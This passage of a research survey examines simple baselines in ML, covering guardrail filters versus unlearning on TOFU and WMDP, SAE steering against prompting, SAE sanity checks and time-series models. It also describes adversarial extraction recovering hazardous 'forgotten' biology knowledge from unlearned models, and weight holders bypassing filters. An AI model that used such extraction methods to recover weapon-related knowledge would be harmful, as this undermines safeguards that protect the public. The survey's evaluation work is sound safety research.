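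The prompt also affected unrelated tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options per question, the prompt lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model scored 55.7%. On three other tests, the prompt's effect ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 10.5.

The second benchmark, TOFU, contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. A one-line prompt did not change the model's answers at all, so Thaker and colleagues tried four filters. The simplest withheld any answer that contained the name of an author to be forgotten. Each cell gives the share of forget questions blocked, followed by the share of other questions answered correctly:

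| Filter | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| GPT-4, asked whether the answer concerns a listed author | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, asked the same | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with a trained linear classifier | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |

Name matching missed some questions because their answers did not repeat the name. When the researchers later made the filter read the question too, it blocked 100%, 100% and 99.7% of questions. The one question it missed contained only a surname.

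The third benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for knowledge that could help people make weapons or launch cyberattacks. A one-letter answer gives a filter too little to check, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. They asked a Llama model whether a question concerned subjects such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If the question was unsuitable, they instructed the main model to give a random wrong answer. They also tried a prompt without a filter: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly."

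The main fine-tuning method in the comparison was RMU, which pushes the model's activations on dangerous texts towards a random direction. In the first three columns below, lower is better and random guessing scores 25%. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
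| SSD (an older unlearning method) | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% | 6.81 |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% | 6.48 |

Thaker and colleagues describe guardrails as comparable to fine-tuning. The filter was comparable to SSD, but it lowered biology accuracy only half as much as RMU did. RMU left chemistry accuracy unchanged. The case for guardrails is therefore much stronger on TOFU than on WMDP.

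### When is a filter a fair rival?

Thaker and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through an interface its developer controls, and that they ask ordinary questions without trying to trick it. These users see only the outputs, so it makes no difference to them whether the developer changed the model or added a filter. Thaker and colleagues also argue that unlearning personal data makes little sense under other conditions, because a developer who has released a model's weights can't recall the old copies.

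That argument doesn't cover a developer who removes dangerous knowledge before releasing the weights for the first time. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, so a filter can't replace unlearning in this case. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a more elaborate method that redirects activations while the model runs. A user with access to the weights can recover the original model.

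The filter succeeds on TOFU by blocking questions about the right authors, but it removes nothing from the model. Blocking those questions is therefore not evidence of removal, and the filter's success doesn't show that filters can replace unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes suppressing an output from unlearning, and adds that changing a model's parameters doesn't prove that unlearning succeeded.

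Even this conclusion applies only to some of TOFU's measures. The benchmark's main measure, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten authors. A filter that always gives the same refusal would fail this test, since a retrained model makes up an answer. Thaker and colleagues reply that an ordinary user could never compare the two models. That is a good defence of filters as a product, but an auditor still needs such a test to check whether the data are gone.

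### Questions that mix the two sets

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that unlearning benchmarks in general are weak measures of progress. They found that of 72 unlearning papers from 2024, 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions. A method can do well on such a benchmark by learning to tell the two sets apart.

ECO, a published unlearning method, trains a classifier to recognize forget questions and then corrupts them before they reach the model. The testing software for WMDP introduces every question with its topic, and many of the retain topics contain the word "college". The classifier in the first version of ECO had accidentally learned to rely on this introduction, and without it was right only 37% of the time. Thaker and colleagues had a related problem with their own classifier, which did no better than chance when they trained it on WMDP's scientific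 texts and worked only after they trained it on half of the test questions.

They then asked about two TOFU authors at once, one to be forgotten and one to be retained. A retrained model invented an answer about the first and answered correctly about the second. ECO and a method that trains the model to refuse did much worse on the question about the retained author than when it was asked alone, usually because they refused to answer either question. Gradient ascent's accuracy changed less but was lower to begin with. The name filter would fail this test too, because it withholds the whole response.

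In another test, they replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget texts. The original model generally did slightly better on the altered questions, but RMU's accuracy fell by about 28 points, almost to the level of guessing. This is strong evidence of a flaw in RMU because both models took the same altered test.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended both tests in a benchmark called BLUR. With a wider choice of inserted terms, RMU lost 11 points, while gradient ascent and two other methods barely changed. In the paired-question test, the overlap with the original model's answers to retain questions fell from 0.31 to 0.14 after gradient ascent on Harry Potter when a forget question came first. Unlearning may not have caused the whole drop, because Hu and colleagues don't report how much the original model's own answers change when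 it gets two questions. They also found that simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched newer ones.

### A simpler training objective

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a popular replacement for gradient ascent. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer in the forget set, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. NPO uses

forget loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(p / p₀))

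where β is a setting and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The loss can't fall below 0, so the model has less and less to gain from making p smaller. However, NPO considers only the ratio of p to p₀. Lowering a memorized answer from 90% to 45% counts the same as lowering a barely known one from 1% to 0.5%.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, removed the original model from the formula and divided by the answer's length n, measured in tokens. Their method, SimNPO, uses

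forget loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/n) × log p)

When models were trained to forget 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, SimNPO scored 0.99 on forget quality, compared with 0.79 for NPO, and 0.58 on a measure of the model's remaining usefulness, compared with 0.57. At 10%, SimNPO scored 0.45 on forget quality, compared with 0.29 for NPO, and 0.62 on remaining usefulness, compared with 0.55. On WMDP, both methods reduced biology accuracy to 26%, but SimNPO kept 48% accuracy on MMLU and NPO kept 44%. RMU left biology accuracy higher, at 32%, but kept 57% on MMLU.

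These results support replacing NPO with SimNPO, but they don't support the idea that simplicity caused the gain. Fan and colleagues showed that dividing by length also improves an older method that never used the original model, so part of SimNPO's gain probably comes from this addition. On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, they tuned SimNPO and kept the best version from its training, but ran NPO with the benchmark's settings. The comparison on TOFU is fairer because they searched for good settings for both methods.

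### Stricter tests of removal

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares twelve fine-tuning methods on WMDP. It adds open-ended questions because a wrong multiple-choice answer may mean either that the model has forgotten the fact or that it can no longer answer anything. The original Llama 3 model's answers to the open-ended questions contained the correct fact 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU, 2% after NPO and 0% after SimNPO.

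NPO answered one sample question with a meaningless string repeated over and over, even though the last two results look excellent. It also did much worse than RMU at following instructions and solving arithmetic problems, although the two had similar scores on multiple-choice tests of general ability. RMU ranked first when the study combined scores for forgetting and general ability.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, present WMDP++, which adds two checks. One is a set of deliberate attempts to extract the forgotten answers, an idea close to adaptive evaluation. The other is a set of harmless expert questions on neighbouring topics. These are some of the biology results:

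| Model and method | Direct questions | Most successful extraction | MMLU | Harmless neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69% | – | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 29% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 66% | – | 59% | 98% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 32% | 36% | 58% | 47% |

On direct questions, RMU and SimNPO are almost tied on the Llama model, but extraction recovered most of what SimNPO had seemed to remove. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU erases knowledge more robustly. However, a predictor that always chose the first option would resist every extraction attempt equally well, and the other results suggest that RMU resisted extraction because it damaged the model broadly. It also destroyed the Llama model's knowledge of harmless biology, and in the cybersecurity tests it reduced the same model's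 MMLU score to 23%, slightly below chance.

There are only 100 harmless questions per subject. GPT-5.2 wrote them, and a human expert checked only those on cybersecurity. Even so, a few bad questions could not explain a fall from 100% to 26%.

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests whether a model has forgotten a person or only the link to the person's name. Its questions describe a person without giving the name and ask which other fact is true of that person. After three kinds of unlearning aimed at Elon Musk, a Qwen model still answered 58% to 69% of these questions correctly and named Musk in its written reasoning about 90% of the time. A Llama model scored only 35% to 40%, but it had also lost about half or more of its accuracy on people it was supposed to remember.

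For less famous people, the models never wrote the name but still got 60% to 90% right. Maharjan and Liu treat this as knowledge that survived unlearning. Some of that accuracy could come from good guesses based on the description, and testing a model retrained without data about the person would show how much.

### Do researchers still run the simple baselines?

Maharjan and Liu say that current unlearning methods act as superficial output filters, but they did not test an actual filter. Diamant and colleagues and *Under the Microscope* didn't test one either, and BLUR's main tests also leave out guardrails, so we don't know how well a filter would do on these benchmarks. A name filter that also checked the model's reasoning would probably have caught most of the answers about Musk and missed those about obscure people. The WMDP filter rejects questions too advanced for a general college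 exam, so it would probably block many of the harmless expert questions in WMDP++.

Some papers that propose new methods do include guardrails as baselines. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) compares its method with a prompt, and *ICCU* (2026) compares its method with a language-model filter and a linear classifier. Both took these baselines from Thaker and colleagues.

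A baseline that works worse than the original can exaggerate a new method's lead. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study of research ideas from people and language models, includes an example project that tested a system of several GPT-4 sessions on WMDP. The project's version of the filter cut the MT-Bench score from 7.99 to 1.93, whereas Thaker and colleagues' filter had cut it only from 7.33 to 6.48. The new system scored 7.57, but its lead would have been much smaller if the filter had worked as well as it did in the original paper.

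## Do prompts and mean differences beat sparse autoencoders at steering and detecting concepts?

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, so that the text moves towards a chosen concept such as baseball. Unlike fine-tuning for unlearning, it doesn't change the model's parameters. Researchers became interested in steering partly because users can get around instructions in a prompt with a jailbreak. A popular tool for steering is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations into simpler components. In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods, and the SAEs usually did worse.

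### Adding a direction

As a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in this space. If so, adding the right direction should make the model write about the concept:

steered activation = h + α × w

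Here h is the original activation, w is the direction (called a steering vector) and α is the strength. The same direction can also detect the concept. As with a linear probe, we take a weighted sum of the numbers in h, using w as the weights. The sum should be high when the concept is present.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means:

w = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

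Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on texts about baseball and (1, 1) on other texts. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. Steering with a strength of 4 adds 4 times the scaled difference, which turns the activation (1, 2) into (5, 2).

An SAE finds thousands of directions at once, without labelled texts:

feature activations: z = σ(W × h + b)

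reconstruction of h = z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + … + c

The first line is the encoder, in which σ sets most entries of z to zero. The second line is the decoder, whose directions d₁, d₂ and so on form the dictionary. Training keeps the reconstruction close to h and few entries of z above zero. Each entry of z, together with its direction, is a feature.

Features have no labels after training, so researchers usually have another language model read the texts that activate a feature most and label it. To steer, they pick a feature by its label and add its direction to h. This is the same operation as steering with a difference in means, except that the direction comes from a different source.

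### 500 concepts and three ratings

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer, taken from the labels of published SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. Difference in means and the other supervised methods learned from these examples, while the standard SAE method used only the feature's label.

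To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how closely it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

In one example, the concept was positive sentiment and the instruction was to explain natural selection. A prompted model got ratings of 1, 2 and 2, so its score was 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A model steered with an SAE feature described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants, and got 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. The overall score is 0 if any rating is 0, as when a fluent answer ignores the concept.

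To test detection, they measured how well each method separated new texts with the concept from texts without it. Some of the texts without it contained a related word used in a different sense. These are averages over the two models and four layers:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 92.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 93.8% |
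| Difference in means | 0.239 | 94.2% |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 69.5% |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 91.7% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 94.0% |
| Counting words | – | 91.4% |

For steering, a language model wrote the prompt, which was an instruction to include the concept. For detection, a language model rated each text. Wu and colleagues proposed ReFT-r1, a new method, in the same paper. It trains a single direction to detect and steer at the same time.

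Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE at steering. A method would average 0.165 if 11 in every 100 responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

Difference in means had a much smaller lead over the SAE. It won on 59% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win, and on only 52% in the later layer of the larger model. The linear probe and three other ways of finding a direction did worse than the SAE. The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is therefore well supported for prompts but only weakly for simple steering vectors.

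Wu and colleagues also tried the steering method that researchers at Anthropic usually use, which sets a feature's activation to a fixed value instead of adding the feature's direction. The SAE's average fell to 0.088, so their choice to add the direction did not put the SAE at a disadvantage.

### How much of the gap is labelling?

The SAE's low detection score comes mostly from how its features were labelled. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to choose the feature that best separated texts with and without the concept, the SAE's AUROC rose from 69.5% to 91.7%, closing 90% of the gap to difference in means.

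A wrong label hurts the SAE but not difference in means. Suppose a feature responds to the word "bank" but is labeled "financial institutions". Difference in means derives its direction from examples written for that label, while the SAE has to detect financial institutions with a feature for the word "bank". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAE's results.

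High detection scores on this benchmark are weak evidence that a method has found a concept inside the model, because a classifier that only counted words reached 91.4%. This classifier is a blind baseline, since it never uses the Gemma model's activations, yet its recovered share relative to difference in means is 94%. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical quirks of text written by language models.

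Labelled examples did not improve steering: the SAE scored 0.157 with them and 0.165 without them. A feature that responds to a concept may not make the model write about that concept.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in a text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. One input feature in an early layer of a Gemma model responded to the word "primary". Strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Strengthening an output feature for hair, in a later layer, produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

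To find output features, Arad and colleagues list the words that a feature's direction should promote. They then strengthen the feature while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and check whether any of those words become likely. The resulting output score needs only one pass through the model and no labelled examples. They kept features with an output score of at least 0.1 and tested them on the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2-9B:

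| Method and source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but only part of it came from the filter. The filter raised the SAE's score by 86% on layer 20 and 21% on layer 31, compared with their own unfiltered scores. On layer 31, three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 came from other differences between the two studies.

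Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They also averaged each rating over several responses before taking the harmonic mean, instead of taking each response's harmonic mean and averaging those. This can raise the score but never lower it. For example, suppose one response is rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. Each has a harmonic mean of 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

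Arad and colleagues also scored only the features that passed the filter, but compared them with other methods' scores on all the concepts. In their tests across all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. A user whose concept belongs to a rejected feature would need another method. A fair comparison would require scoring ReFT-r1 and LoRA on the same reduced set of concepts, with the same judge.

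Even so, the improvement over the unfiltered SAE shows that feature choice matters, at least on layer 20. Later work supports this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer, and suggests adding related features that this ranking misses. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the number of similar directions around a feature in the dictionary partly predicts how much strength the feature needs. Researchers can make this prediction without running the model. On a Qwen model, however, the number indicated only whether a feature could steer at all.

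### Labels from people

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was often active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely active in others. They also required a minimum output score, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags.

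With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums, but it still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their procedure on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on a layer and four forums they had not used for tuning. They could not steer a Llama model well with the same approach.

Jørgensen and Hansen misread AxBench when they suggest that it understated SAEs partly by using one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues write that they selected the strength for each method "independently for every concept". Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, with 20 instructions per feature instead of ten.

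Their control experiment also suggests that steering strength doesn't explain the improvement. With 100 random features and the usual automatic labels, they got scores largely consistent with those in AxBench, so the improvement came mainly from the choice of features and labels. The features their procedure selected steered better than random ones even with the old labels, so the choice of features contributed too.

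One weakness of the comparison with LoRA is that LoRA's score comes from the 500 AxBench concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. The tags are simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the AxBench labels, so LoRA might have too. Keeping only the 50 best matches also leaves out tags for which the SAE has no good feature, while LoRA can learn any concept from examples.

On the concept rating alone, the SAE scored nearly as well as prompting, so most of the overall gap must come from how well they follow the instruction and how fluently they write. For example, a model steered towards China was asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended sights in Beijing. It got full marks for the concept and 0 overall. A model steered towards alcohol did better, correctly translating "good evening" into French and then adding a warning about excessive drinking.

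Some of the gap may also come from how the judge scores outputs. A model steered towards Spain wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen found several such cases, though a small trial with students produced no clear evidence that the judge favours one method.

### Is a prompt a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen say that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. The AxBench results fit this objection. Prompting averaged 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE averaged about 0.16 on both. A model that follows instructions better gives prompting an advantage unrelated to steering.

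The objection matters little if the aim is to control a model. A developer who wants answers about baseball can use whatever works, even if prompts are effective because of earlier training. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this. They call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful than prompting in real products. Steering would still be worth using if it worked where prompts fail, such as against users who try to override the developer's instructions. AxBench used ordinary instructions, so its scores don't measure this.

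The objection is stronger when a researcher steers with a feature to understand the model, for example to check whether the feature's label is right. If strengthening a "dinosaur" feature makes the model suggest dinosaur-themed names for a video channel about graduate schools, the label is probably correct. A prompt can't provide that evidence, because it doesn't act on the feature. For this purpose, the proper comparison is with steering along other directions, such as a difference in means or a random vector.

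### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a largely random one. They trained three versions of an SAE, each with one part restricted. The first has random feature directions that never change. The second lets the directions change but keeps them close to their random starting points. The third has a random encoder, so chance largely determines which texts activate each feature.

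In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described a feature based on texts that activated it. Another copy then used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.50. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and the best restricted version scored 0.87.

The causal editing test replaces some features of a word such as "Paris" with those of "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. These results are for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

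| Version | Variation in activations explained | Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Each comparison uses the restricted version that scored best on that test. For causal editing, that was the version whose directions could still change.

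That version is less random than it sounds, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). A direction at this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction unrelated to the starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the starting points would almost never be close to a given true feature, but partial alignment might be enough to score well. A stricter version with a minimum similarity of 0.95 still had an editing score of 0.68, which is better evidence for their argument.

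The versions with a completely fixed part did worse at editing. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it leaves every other fact alone but never changes the intended one. The version with a random encoder achieved about 64% of the fully trained SAE's improvement over that score, and the one with fixed random directions achieved about 25%. On a later layer, even the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51, so ties on that layer are little evidence that the versions edit equally well.

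Training does help, since the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variation, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing, across two models and three layers. The results still show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

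### The TopK exception

Nobody knows a real model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features (one found only three). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

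TopK keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, while the other designs let the number vary. Korznikov and colleagues think this leaves less room for alternative solutions. When some true features were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in real models, TopK found 43% of the true features and the other designs found 7% to 9%, with all four mostly missing the rare ones.

On real activations, restricted versions of TopK did about as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simple artificial data. But they consider the tests they used unable to recognize true features, so the fully trained version may have found more of them without scoring higher. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with more realistic correlations between features.

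### Probes and a change of plans

Detecting a concept from activations is useful for safety, for example in filters for harmful requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make better detectors under difficult conditions. They expected the features to help, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns.

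SAE-based probes won on some datasets, but with many datasets some wins will occur by chance, and a user needs to know in advance when to use the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared collections of methods with and without SAE probes. They could not design a collection with SAE probes that consistently beat collections of ordinary methods alone.

They also re-examined tasks on which SAEs had looked promising, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. SAEs worked on these tasks, but simple methods without them achieved similar results, which weakens the case for SAEs.

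The study changed its authors' assessment of SAEs. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe the results as "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months earlier. They also warn that better reconstruction of activations may not make an SAE more useful. In the paper, they call for testing interpretability methods on practical tasks against strong baselines, and leave open whether SAEs help with other tasks. For instance, an ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so it can't replace an SAE for discovering concepts researchers hadn't thought to look for.

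Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Smith and colleagues announced in an informal report that, because of these and related results, the team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now.

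## How do simple-baseline papers themselves mislead?

Researchers who publish a simple baseline can make the same mistakes as the people they criticize. When Regina Barzilay asked Daumé whether his baselines had the same information as his proposed method, she was worried that the new method might have an unfair advantage. The simple method can have one too, as in AxBench, where difference in means had labelled examples that the standard SAE method lacked.

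### More history for the simple model

By 2022, researchers had built a series of Transformers for forecasting hundreds of steps ahead. A Transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and it uses a mechanism called attention to relate each part of its input to the others. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five Transformers with models that have a single layer:

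forecast = W × past values

Each predicted value is a weighted sum of past values. With hourly data, the model can learn a daily pattern by putting most of the weight on the value from 24 hours earlier. Zeng and colleagues also tried two variants. DLinear splits the past values into a moving average and a remainder, and applies separate weights to each. NLinear subtracts the last value from the input and adds it back to the forecast.

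On nine datasets, including road traffic, electricity use and exchange rates, the best linear model's mean squared error was usually 20% to 50% lower than that of FEDformer, the strongest Transformer. However, the linear models used the previous 336 time steps as input, and the Transformers used only 96. Zeng and colleagues explained that linear models need long inputs, while the Transformers' forecasts got no better, and sometimes got worse, with longer ones.

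The difference did matter on some data. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave the basic linear model only 96 time steps of input. On ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from electricity-grid equipment, the linear model's error was higher than FEDformer's at all four forecast lengths.

But it doesn't explain the overall result. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) later ran FEDformer with six input lengths and kept its best score each time, but DLinear still had the lower error in 29 of 32 comparisons.

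Other researchers then put the linear model at a disadvantage by giving every method 96 input steps. With that setting, DLinear's error on weather data was about 0.196, compared with 0.176 after tuning that included the input length. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) argues that such fixed inputs make comparisons unfair. It is better to choose the input length for each method separately, using held-out data.

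### A broad title for nine datasets

The title of Zeng and colleagues' paper refers to time-series forecasting in general, but their conclusion is narrower. They say that researchers had exaggerated the abilities of Transformers "at least for the existing LTSF [long-term time-series forecasting] benchmarks".

Those benchmarks had little variety, with four of the nine datasets coming from the same kind of grid equipment. On exchange rates, repeating the last known value beat every Transformer, and it tied with DLinear at two of the four forecast lengths, so there was little for any method to predict. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) attributes the linear models' success to their ability to learn regular cycles, and notes that they struggle when a series has no cycle or when several series have different ones.

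Nie and colleagues replied within months with PatchTST, a Transformer that reads short stretches of a series instead of single values. They also had it process each series separately. With 336 past steps for both, PatchTST had a lower error than DLinear in 30 of 32 comparisons, although a third of those wins were by less than 2%. These are some of the errors (lower is better):

| Data and steps ahead | FEDformer, best input length | DLinear | NLinear | PatchTST |
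|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 96 | 0.576 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.367 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.152 |
| Electricity, 720 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.469 | 0.472 | 0.440 | 0.449 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.412 | 0.605 | 0.394 | 0.379 |

Nie and colleagues compared PatchTST only with DLinear and not with NLinear, which made PatchTST look better. For 720-step forecasts on ETTh2, PatchTST's lead was 37% over DLinear but only 4% over NLinear. On ETTh1, NLinear did slightly better than PatchTST at all four forecast lengths. The NLinear scores come from Zeng and colleagues.

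PatchTST also owed much of its success to processing each series separately, an idea from the linear models. On the traffic data, a version of PatchTST that mixed the series had an error of 0.595, worse than DLinear's. So the reply showed that Transformers can forecast well, but it also confirmed that the earlier ones were badly designed for these datasets.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

On the older benchmarks, the two kinds of model are still close. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tuned DLinear and four newer models equally on 14 datasets. The newer models included PatchTST and iTransformer, which applies attention across series. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3. DLinear's was 3.21, and the others' were between 2.93 and 3.00.

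The averages depended heavily on one dataset of brain recordings. With that dataset included, iTransformer's error averaged 0.57 and DLinear's 0.80, but without it the figures were 0.48 and 0.51. An expanded version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and reaches a similar conclusion.

Linear models still win some comparisons outright. In *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), where models forecast temperature from other measurements, NLinear had a test error of 0.52 and a standard Transformer had 1.44. The Transformer's error on validation data was 0.53, so it failed mainly when the test data differed from the validation data.

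Results on broader benchmarks favour Transformers. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced 97 forecasting tasks from 55 datasets. On tasks with several related series, the Transformer PatchTST had an average rank of 5.0 among 21 methods, and the linear model DLinear had 13.5. Their errors in predicting the range of likely values were 0.53 and 0.78, on a scale where repeating the previous season's values scores 1. DLinear therefore recovered only 46% of PatchTST's improvement over this seasonal rule. Zeng and colleagues had designed DLinear to predict single values, but it did worse than the seasonal rule at that, with 1.62 times the percentage error.

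The leading models on GIFT-Eval are now Transformers and other networks trained on large collections of series, which can forecast a new series without further training. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the error of one of them, TimesFM 3.0, was between 51% and 70% of the seasonal rule's error in all eight categories of short-term forecast. The answer to Zeng and colleagues' question, whether Transformers are effective for time series forecasting, therefore depends on the data and the amount of training. Their criticism of the 2022 Transformers was largely right on the nine datasets they used.

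### Strong against what?

Even a comparison with a strong baseline on varied data may not show whether a technique is useful. In his 2014 essay, Daumé criticized the assumption that if a technique improves a strong system, it will improve a weaker one at least as much. His example was a neural network for machine translation that raised a strong system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 6 points. As far as he had heard, other groups that tried the network had gained only 1 or 2 points.

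Daumé suggested that the network had fixed a weakness that was serious in the first system but less serious in the others. Two systems can have similar scores but different weaknesses, so a single ranking can't fully describe how strong they are.

His evidence was anecdotal, but the domain generalization tests show the same effect. DiWA helped ordinary training much more than it helped ERM++. A component that adds nothing to one strong baseline may still help another that lacks whatever made the component redundant.

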